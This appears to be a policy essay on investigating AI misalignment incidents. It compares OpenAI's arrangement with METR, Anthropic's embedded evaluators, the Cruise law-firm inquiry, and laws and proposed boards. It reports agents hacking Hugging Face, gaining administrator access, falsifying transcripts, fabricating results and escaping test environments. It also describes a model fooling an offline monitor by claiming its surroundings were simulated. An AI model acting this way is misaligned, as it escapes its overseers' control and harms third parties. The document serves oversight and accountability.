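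A good reason not to give investigators an unlimited veto is that an investigator who will be blamed for a disaster, but not for a late product, has an incentive to delay everything. Product managers have the opposite incentive. A short automatic hold would be a reasonable compromise. For example, the lead investigator could stop a release for three days on her own authority, and only a named executive could lift the hold early, by giving the board written reasons. This would give the investigator time to look at the evidence and keep the executive accountable for the final decision.

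Finally, someone has to check whether the recommendations were carried out. Under GitLab's procedure, a team can close its review once every remedy has an owner, even if nobody has carried it out. This is defensible because waiting for all the work to finish would leave reviews open for months, but the company then needs another way to find out whether the work was done. Otherwise, the retailer's chatbot team could agree to write new launch tests, lose two engineers, and never write them without anyone noticing.

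Even a finished remedy may not work. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested several of its monitoring systems on transcripts of the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But its new offline monitors, which examine a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. If Anthropic had recorded only that the monitors were in place, it would have counted the offline monitors as a success.

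Someone other than the person who built a remedy should run this kind of test and repeat it after major changes. Three months after the review closes, and again whenever the returns policy changes, the retailer's internal auditor could spend five minutes asking the chatbot about a coat from the sale.

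## Outside investigators invited by the company

Outsiders whom a company invites to investigate usually have no legal right to see anything, so what they can find out depends on the terms the company offers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face, METR published the terms it thought such investigators should have. The next day, OpenAI and METR agreed on much narrower terms.

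### What METR asked for

METR called its proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR did not treat the attack as a one-off. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or fabricating results. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation in depth.

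Several of METR's questions go beyond the event itself, including whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. An episode from the attack on Hugging Face shows why that is hard to answer from transcripts. Agents had found email credentials on a hijacked machine, and one considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that objected had itself found working Hugging Face credentials and discovered how to upload a malicious dataset.

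An investigator can't tell from one transcript whether the model had a firm rule against manipulating people or this agent just happened to object. They could make a good estimate if they were able to restart the model from that point 200 times and vary how useful the email would be.

METR therefore asked for much more than transcripts. The table compares its requests with what the team got at OpenAI.

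| What METR wanted investigators to have | What it would help them find out | What the team had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what makes it more or less likely | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | What happened, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main message board by the third visit |
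| Interviews with staff | How the company collected its data, and what its researchers believed | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| AI-assisted searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | Nothing; training was outside the scope |
| Ideally, ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data and trains a model again | Which part of the training produced the behaviour | Nothing |

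Ablation is the most demanding request because it requires training a large model again, which is expensive. Searching the training data is cheaper and probably the better place to start. If investigators found that agents had left one another messages in thousands of training runs and earned high scores for it, they would have a strong lead before anyone retrained the model.

### Seven questions and eighteen days

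OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

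The first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seven mostly concern what happened in this incident. The agreement left out three of METR's other topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. Other people would have learned the most about the next incident from those three topics.

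OpenAI had good reason to ask whether the test was at fault. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the scope did not allow the investigators to ask whether OpenAI's training was at fault. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the team could only report the remark, not pursue it. A reader could easily conclude that the test mattered more than the training, even though the investigators had been able to examine only the test.

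OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model first gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the second date, but checking the first was out of scope. Almost everything the team read came from 7 July or later, which is probably why The Indian Express described the scope as a single week.

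These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May. They also excluded what happened between 13 and 19 July, when, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Platformer, agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" supporting the company's virtual machines. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that this was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He has a point, because an agent that breaks into another company can do a great deal of damage, but one that controls its developer's machines may also be able to interfere with the developer's attempts to stop it.

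A narrow scope can still be the right choice for a first inquiry. Three people could not have examined two months of activity in six days, and METR had suggested that a short investigation could establish basic facts before a longer one. But nobody announced a longer investigation. OpenAI's report covers the whole period in less depth, so for most of those two months the public has only the company's account of what happened inside OpenAI.

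The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. For example, the team thought the hacking filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but it could not test this.

### Working inside OpenAI

The three investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express, and they stayed until ten each night. They had 18 person-days in all over three visits. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said they learned about some of the most important ideas, including how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day.

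They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of records. The correspondence shows how they got more.

| Date (August 2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The team submits a first draft, which states that it can't draw confident conclusions |
| 2 | OpenAI comments on the draft and invites the team back |
| 3 | The team proposes a much broader set of records, but offers to continue without it if the report describes the gaps |
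| After 3 | OpenAI chooses to continue without it, because collecting everything would take substantially longer |
| 7 | After a second visit, the team submits a draft warning that it has a minority of the relevant activity |
| 12 | OpenAI confirms this with a larger sample and invites the team back to study a fuller set |
| 13–14 | The team sends a revised request, and OpenAI agrees to most of it |
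| 19–24 | After the third visit, the two sides exchange drafts, comments and redactions |
| 26 | Both publish their reports |

The team's main bargaining power seems to have been its freedom to describe the gaps in print. OpenAI could decline a request for records, but it would then have had to publish alongside a report describing how much was missing. OpenAI may have had another reason to share records, such as wanting a better report, and Wijk and colleagues praise its willingness to share data. Either way, an outside investigator should insist on this freedom before starting, because otherwise the company could refuse a request without readers finding out.

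OpenAI read at least four versions of the outside investigators' report and used their work in its own, but they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Both reports appeared on the same day, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. If OpenAI had shown the investigators its draft, even for a day, they could have pointed out any claims that conflicted with the transcripts.

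### What OpenAI could remove

The two sides agreed at the outset that the report could describe the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It used this right to cut some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

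The limit on excerpts probably did little harm to the main findings, which are based on patterns across many transcripts. It matters more for claims about the agents' motives. A paraphrase such as "this will help my peers" contains the investigator's interpretation, and readers who suspect a misreading can't check the original. In one case, the team was so unsure what an agent meant that it printed neither the excerpt nor a paraphrase.

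The report opens with a redaction statement so that readers can tell whether the cuts affected the findings. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators could have qualified the statement if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to mention it. A company that withholds a fact therefore has more difficulty concealing the omission.

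Investigators' statements about what a company removed from their report depend on what the investigators consider important. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of several companies, that companies had removed some interesting details that supported the report's key claims. These removals did not lead to a qualified statement or a note in the text. An unqualified statement means that the conclusions are intact, though some of the evidence for them may be missing.

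OpenAI's comments may have influenced the report more than its redactions did. In response to the comments, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since OpenAI's engineers knew the systems better. But a change of emphasis can soften a finding without removing any confidential information, and the redaction statement doesn't cover such changes. Investigators could publish the company's comments and their own replies, or at least a list of the substantive changes.

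### Money and future access

The free API credits were a smaller gift than their value of about $400,000 suggests, because they paid for analysis of OpenAI's own incident and METR had other sources of money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the credits were worth less than 1% of that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded through donations, although companies also give it access and credits that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

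If a donor withdraws, METR can look for another, but it can investigate inside OpenAI only with OpenAI's permission. The concern about future invitations that Wijk and colleagues acknowledge therefore limits their independence more than the credits do.

METR had admitted more specifically in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its relationships with companies had led it to offer participants a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrain from making an unflattering claim. The August report contains no comparable statement about omitted claims, and its authors stand by what they wrote about the seven questions.

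METR's worry is reasonable. If two nonprofits offer to investigate and one is known for fighting every redaction, a company with a free choice will tend to pick the other. Without access, the stricter group will publish nothing, and the public may learn less than it would from a more accommodating investigator. But the same reasoning can justify almost any concession, and an investigator who always gives way a little to be invited back may never use the influence she was saving.

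OpenAI invited METR back. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its employees and one from Redwood to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents. They found several new weaknesses. This work addressed part of what the August scope had left out. It also suggests that METR did not lose its access by publishing unflattering findings in August. But OpenAI had reviewed those findings before publication, so we can't infer from the invitation how the company would have reacted to a report it disliked.

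### The case against calling it independent

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for involving outsiders and described the three researchers as among the most respected in their field. But they objected that OpenAI, which had strong financial and institutional interests in the outcome, chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and would decide what to do about the findings.

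A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI could edit the text, could refuse access next time, and would benefit from telling the public that outsiders had investigated, but also thought the authors had done a great job under the circumstances. In reply to similar complaints, another reader said that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when the first set of records proved inadequate.

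OpenAI defends itself by saying that it invited the researchers, supported publication and set a precedent. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations. Wijk and colleagues also call the exercise an excellent precedent, and value the chance to start while OpenAI's own inquiry was under way.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Jackson and Ford quote Cotra's view that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. They disagree about whether a limited inquiry makes a better one more likely. A limited inquiry could give the next company a standard to match, but it could also reduce the pressure for anything stronger, because a company can point to its independent report when someone proposes a law. There is not yet enough experience to know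 which effect is larger.

The investigators disclosed that they felt pressure to be gentle with OpenAI. Findings that embarrassed the company, such as the attack by about 700 agents, are therefore more credible than they would be from a critic looking for scandal, while praise for its openness is weaker evidence. Readers should be most careful about drawing conclusions from what the report omits. For example, it doesn't discuss OpenAI's supervision of the test because that was outside its scope, so the omission isn't evidence that the supervision was good or bad.

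Companies also have legitimate secrets. A detailed account of how the research model learned to be so persistent might help a competitor build a similar one, and outside groups can be hacked. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify making investigators read sensitive records in the company's offices, and perhaps cutting technical details from the public report, but they don't justify limiting what investigators can ask. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

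### Anthropic's agreements with METR

On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement under which METR would investigate the break-ins by Claude models for eight weeks, with a possible extension and broad access to transcripts and staff. Eight weeks gives investigators time to find a gap in the records, ask for what is missing, and then rethink their conclusions, all of which METR's team had to do in three short visits at OpenAI.

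A second arrangement, announced on 15 October, isn't tied to one event. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA reports that METR can publish independent assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can still redact limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

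Anthropic's terms improve on OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic can remove only material that fits a limited category, whereas OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public, so the investigators had to argue for what stayed in. Anthropic also accepted its terms before anyone knew what the next incident would be, when it had less reason to shape the scope around a particular embarrassment.

The exception for privileged information could be large. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and companies often put lawyers in charge of serious internal investigations. If Anthropic did so, it might be able to withhold some of the most useful records, such as interview notes or an early analysis of what went wrong. METR could reduce this risk by agreeing with Anthropic in advance that transcripts, alerts and ordinary staff messages are never privileged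 merely because a lawyer later collected them.

Security companies quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed about whether six people are enough. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the oversight as exactly what people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compared them with the larger, rotating teams of examiners who work inside big banks. These comments are brief and come from people who sell security services, but Krell's comparison is useful. Six people have 120 person-days in a month of 20 working days, more than six times what the team had at OpenAI. That should be enough to investigate one incident well, but it is far too little to check everything Anthropic does, so METR will have to choose what not to check.

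An investigator who spends a year in a company's offices learns where its records are and whom to ask, but she also makes friends there and may begin to see its habits as normal. Rotating out two of the six investigators every few months would limit this without losing everything the group had learned.

### What redaction did to another METR report

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows how much a company can remove without changing the conclusions. METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, describes the study as separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not test the October terms.

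Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted the criticism, writing "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he said that explaining what was driving the speedup would have given other developers a way to go faster.

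METR was able to publish its conclusion even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, and came out shortly before the company's planned stock market flotation. The redactions limited how far others could check the estimate. This matters because METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and its own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence.

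The same right would do more damage to an incident report. Readers of a study of research speed mainly want the estimate, while engineers at other companies read an incident report to learn the mechanism, such as which training reward encouraged an agent to break out, so that they can look for it in their own systems. If a company removes the mechanism as commercially sensitive, those engineers learn that something went wrong but not what to change. The company could solve this by giving the full version to a regulator and to safety staff at other developers under a confidentiality agreement.

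METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins will be a better test. Eight weeks from 9 September would have ended in early November, but a list of METR's publications dated 23 November includes no report on the break-ins. The delay isn't suspicious in itself, because the agreement allowed for an extension and drafting takes time. Anthropic's terms are promising, but outsiders can't judge how well they worked until the report appears.

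### Hiring a law firm

Hiring lawyers is an older way for companies to bring in outside investigators. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, did this after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not make the dragging clear when it described the crash to regulators.

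Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. An inquiry into the technical causes alone would have led to a software fix without explaining why Cruise was in so much trouble with regulators.

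Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that Cruise staff had played a video of the crash in meetings with officials and relied on it instead of explaining what it showed, although a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

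The lawyers therefore examined what staff knew, whom they told, and why. OpenAI had placed decisions of this kind outside its investigators' scope. Law firms are good at such work because they are used to reconstructing events from messages and interviews. A similar inquiry at OpenAI might have explained the advice of 27 June.

But Cruise was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and it faced several government investigations at the time, so it stood to benefit from a finding that its staff had not meant to deceive anyone. That finding may have been correct, since intent is hard to prove and the firm did criticize Cruise's leaders. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission is a good reason not to treat a hired firm's view of its client's intentions as final, though it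 doesn't show that Quinn Emanuel was biased.

None of these arrangements does well on all six tests of independence. The Anthropic column below describes the October terms.

| Test | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Cruise, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To whom do the investigators report? | METR and Redwood Research | METR | Cruise, as the client |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment from OpenAI, which supplied about $400,000 of API credits | METR is funded by donations; Anthropic supplies computers and offices | Cruise |
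| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI fixed the dates and agreed seven questions with METR | METR can assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Cruise, as the client |
| Who selects and holds the evidence? | OpenAI, which supplied more when asked | Anthropic holds it, but METR can look for itself | Cruise held it; the lawyers reviewed documents and interviewed staff |
| Who controls the published text? | METR and Redwood wrote it; OpenAI could remove non-public information | METR, apart from limited redactions | The lawyers wrote it; Cruise decided to publish it |
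| Does future access or work depend on the company? | Yes, and the investigators say this affected their drafting | Yes, because the arrangement is voluntary | Yes, because the firm may want more work from this client and others like it |

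## Investigations required or run by public authorities

METR can work inside OpenAI or Anthropic only while the company agrees. A law could require companies to admit outside investigators, but most laws on AI incidents require something else. Four duties are easy to confuse: reporting an incident, investigating it, preserving the evidence, and admitting an outside investigator.

A company can fulfil one of these duties while making the others impossible to fulfil. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into another firm's systems, wipes the server the model was using, and emails a regulator ten days later. The email may satisfy a duty to report, but nobody can investigate properly because the evidence on the server is gone.

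| Law | Report | Investigate | Preserve evidence | Admit an outsider | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Within 2 to 15 days | Yes | Keep logs for at least six months; inform authorities before an investigation alters the system | Regulators can demand records | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets deadlines | The code asks for a root-cause analysis | The code asks for incident records to last five years | The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
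| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education and biometric identification. Suppose the clothing retailer has shops in Dublin and buys a program to rank job applicants. The retailer then discovers that the program has been marking down everyone over 50, in breach of EU equality law.

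Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider, here the firm that developed the program, has the main duties. It must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the program probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

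The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Article 73 doesn't require the provider to keep the investigators separate from the product team, so the engineers who built the ranking program could lead the investigation.

While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For example, an engineer who suspects the training data couldn't retrain the only copy of the program before her company informed the authorities. The rule is useful, but the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission or keep a copy. The rule also applies to changes made while investigating, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an emergency repair. OpenAI's repair of 6 July erased the messages its agents had left, and a rule like this one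 would have allowed the same repair once OpenAI had informed the authorities.

The Act separately requires providers to keep logs that are under their control for at least six months, so a provider could not delete them after 30 days, as the retailer did with its chatbot conversations. National authorities can also demand documentation and training data, and in limited circumstances source code. But they do this to check whether the provider has obeyed the law, and they can punish it if it hasn't.

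These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring program, until 2 December 2027, and the rules for systems embedded in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers were planning to delay. Systems already on the market can also get a grace period.

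### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 73 would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because a hacking test isn't one of the high-risk uses. A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The 2026 amendments left the start date of the rules for general-purpose models at 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

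The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed rules for reporting incidents. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the deadlines for other harms are close to those in Article 73 of the Act. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The reports should include a root-cause analysis, which in practice requires an investigation.

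A five-day limit would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI disclosed its models' role a day after making the connection. The later reports might have mattered more. OpenAI told the public that it was reviewing its response processes separately, and it didn't have to say more. The AI Office could have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand an answer. It is debatable, though, whether the Act covers an incident that mostly involved a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

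The code's commitments on assurance are broader and weaker. Signatories should give someone senior, such as the head of internal audit, the job of assuring the board, with outside help where appropriate, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. They should also usually have independent evaluators test their models. Neither commitment gives an outsider the right to reconstruct a particular incident.

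### State laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to such incidents. Each large developer decides whether to include a commitment to investigate in its framework, but must keep that commitment if it does.

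It is unclear whether the July attack would count, and OpenAI would be the first to decide. The attack would probably have to fall under the law's exception for a model that deceives its developer, which Sidhu and colleagues set out. Agents falsified some of their transcripts. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion probably wouldn't apply because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

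SB 53 protects employees who assess safety risks from retaliation when they report certain dangers. This helps investigators, because those employees may know which records to ask for. But the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so engineers at other companies can't learn from them directly.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied its definition of an incident to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition instead. Developers can therefore use the same test in both states to decide whether an event is an incident, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report it.

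Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An audit can bring outsiders into a company before anything goes wrong, and an auditor could check whether staff kept the records an investigator would need. But a right to audit is a poor substitute for a right to investigate, because a company could follow every procedure and still have an incident that nobody understands.

According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

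### What a reporting deadline can't do

Most of these deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. A 15-day deadline might have shortened the delay after OpenAI learned of the break-in, but not the time it took OpenAI to learn of it.

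Several bills in the US Congress would add federal reporting duties. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require reports, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu puts its maximum penalties at $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, combines incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers. It would also override some state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. It could therefore replace parts of the laws in California and New York.

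Larger fines should produce more reports, but someone still has to find out what happened. The fines may also make the reports less informative, since a company facing $20 million a day in fines will have its lawyers write them.

### Proposals for an investigation agency

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. CSET compared reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. In transport, investigation boards identified root causes, and their findings informed safety measures.

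CSET therefore recommended three channels for reporting incidents to a body outside the company. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public could submit reports too. The proposed agency would choose the significant cases, investigate their root causes and recommend changes. The channels would help the agency check a company's account. If the retailer reported one wrong refund and 30 customers reported the same problem, an investigator would know that the retailer had missed other cases.

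Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member board. The president would appoint members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

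In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed a rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. A majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation.

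| Feature | CSET's agency | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to compel evidence | CSET's summary doesn't specify | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; published summaries mention no subpoena |
| Specialist staff | CSET's summary doesn't specify | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts | Could draw on CISA; a companion bill would recruit AI specialists to the agency |
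| Protection for witnesses | CSET's summary doesn't specify | No findings of fault or liability; anonymised near-miss reports | No findings of civil or criminal liability |
| Publication | Would educate the public about AI safety | Public findings and recommendations | Published criteria for choosing cases; regular oversight by Congress |
| Separation from enforcement | An independent board | Operates separately from regulation and enforcement | No regulatory or enforcement power, but part of CISA |

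Markey's bill is the strongest as written because it provides subpoena power and keeps investigation separate from enforcement. Its specialists should also include people trained in human factors, since a malware analyst would be poorly suited to interviewing the person on call. A promise not to assign fault does not protect an engineer from her own employer, so she would also need protection against dismissal, of the kind SB 53 gives to some safety staff.

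A board inside CISA would have trouble investigating the agency's own role in an incident. If an AI agent compromised a federal network that had followed CISA's instructions, the investigators would be examining their colleagues' advice. The NTSB had the same difficulty until Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill has a similar weakness because it would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the federal standards institute, with members chosen by officials such as the institute's director and the commerce secretary.

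Both proposed investigation boards would mainly investigate hacking. Johnson describes Markey's board as covering attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov describes a somewhat wider scope. The Hugging Face incident might qualify because so many developers rely on the platform, but the flattering update to GPT-4o would not. The agency CSET proposes could investigate either case.

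### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following year. Senior officials and industry experts served on it part-time, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

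Although the board had no legal power, it also got Microsoft to correct a public statement, something Microsoft's customers could not do. In September 2023, Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It later told the board that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but left it online. Microsoft corrected it in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

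Microsoft's case is a good argument that cooperation can work, but the company had unusual reasons to cooperate. The victims included the US government, one of its largest customers, and Congress was watching. A company with no government contracts might have declined to cooperate.

At a January 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), senators asked whether the board needed more power. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported subpoenas because companies may have a profit motive for withholding information. John Miller, of a technology trade association, disagreed. The usual argument against subpoenas is that they replace a frank conversation with a legal negotiation. This is a real drawback, but a board can ask first and subpoena only those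 who refuse, and companies may be franker when they know it has that power.

Conflicts of interest were harder to solve. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft, so she stood aside from the Microsoft review. The remaining members criticised Microsoft severely, which shows that industry membership doesn't guarantee a gentle report. But one could reasonably ask whether a board with people from rival companies had been too harsh. The Washington Times noted that conflicts would be difficult to eliminate because cybersecurity experts move between government and private firms.

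Recusing investigators who have conflicts of interest would work less well for AI, because so few experts on advanced models are independent of both the company involved and its rivals. Full-time members of the investigating body who have given up their shares should make the decisions, and company engineers should supply facts, much as manufacturers do under the NTSB's party system.

In January 2025, on the first day of the Trump administration, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which ended the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and it never published a report. DHS didn't need Congress's approval to end it, because the board existed only by executive order.

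DHS had recognized this weakness earlier. Its *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law while keeping it inside the department, but Congress did not pass it. A statute would have made the board harder to abolish, but might not have protected its members. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, although Congress had created the NTSB decades earlier.

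Political dependence can also affect which cases a board takes. Biden's order directed the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian hacking campaign that had reached several federal agencies. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and may have had good reasons, since the flaw was new and urgent. A board that can't refuse a minister, or can't take a case without the minister's agreement, will find it hard to convince anyone that it chose its cases freely. A statute should list the incidents that a board must investigate and let the board add others.

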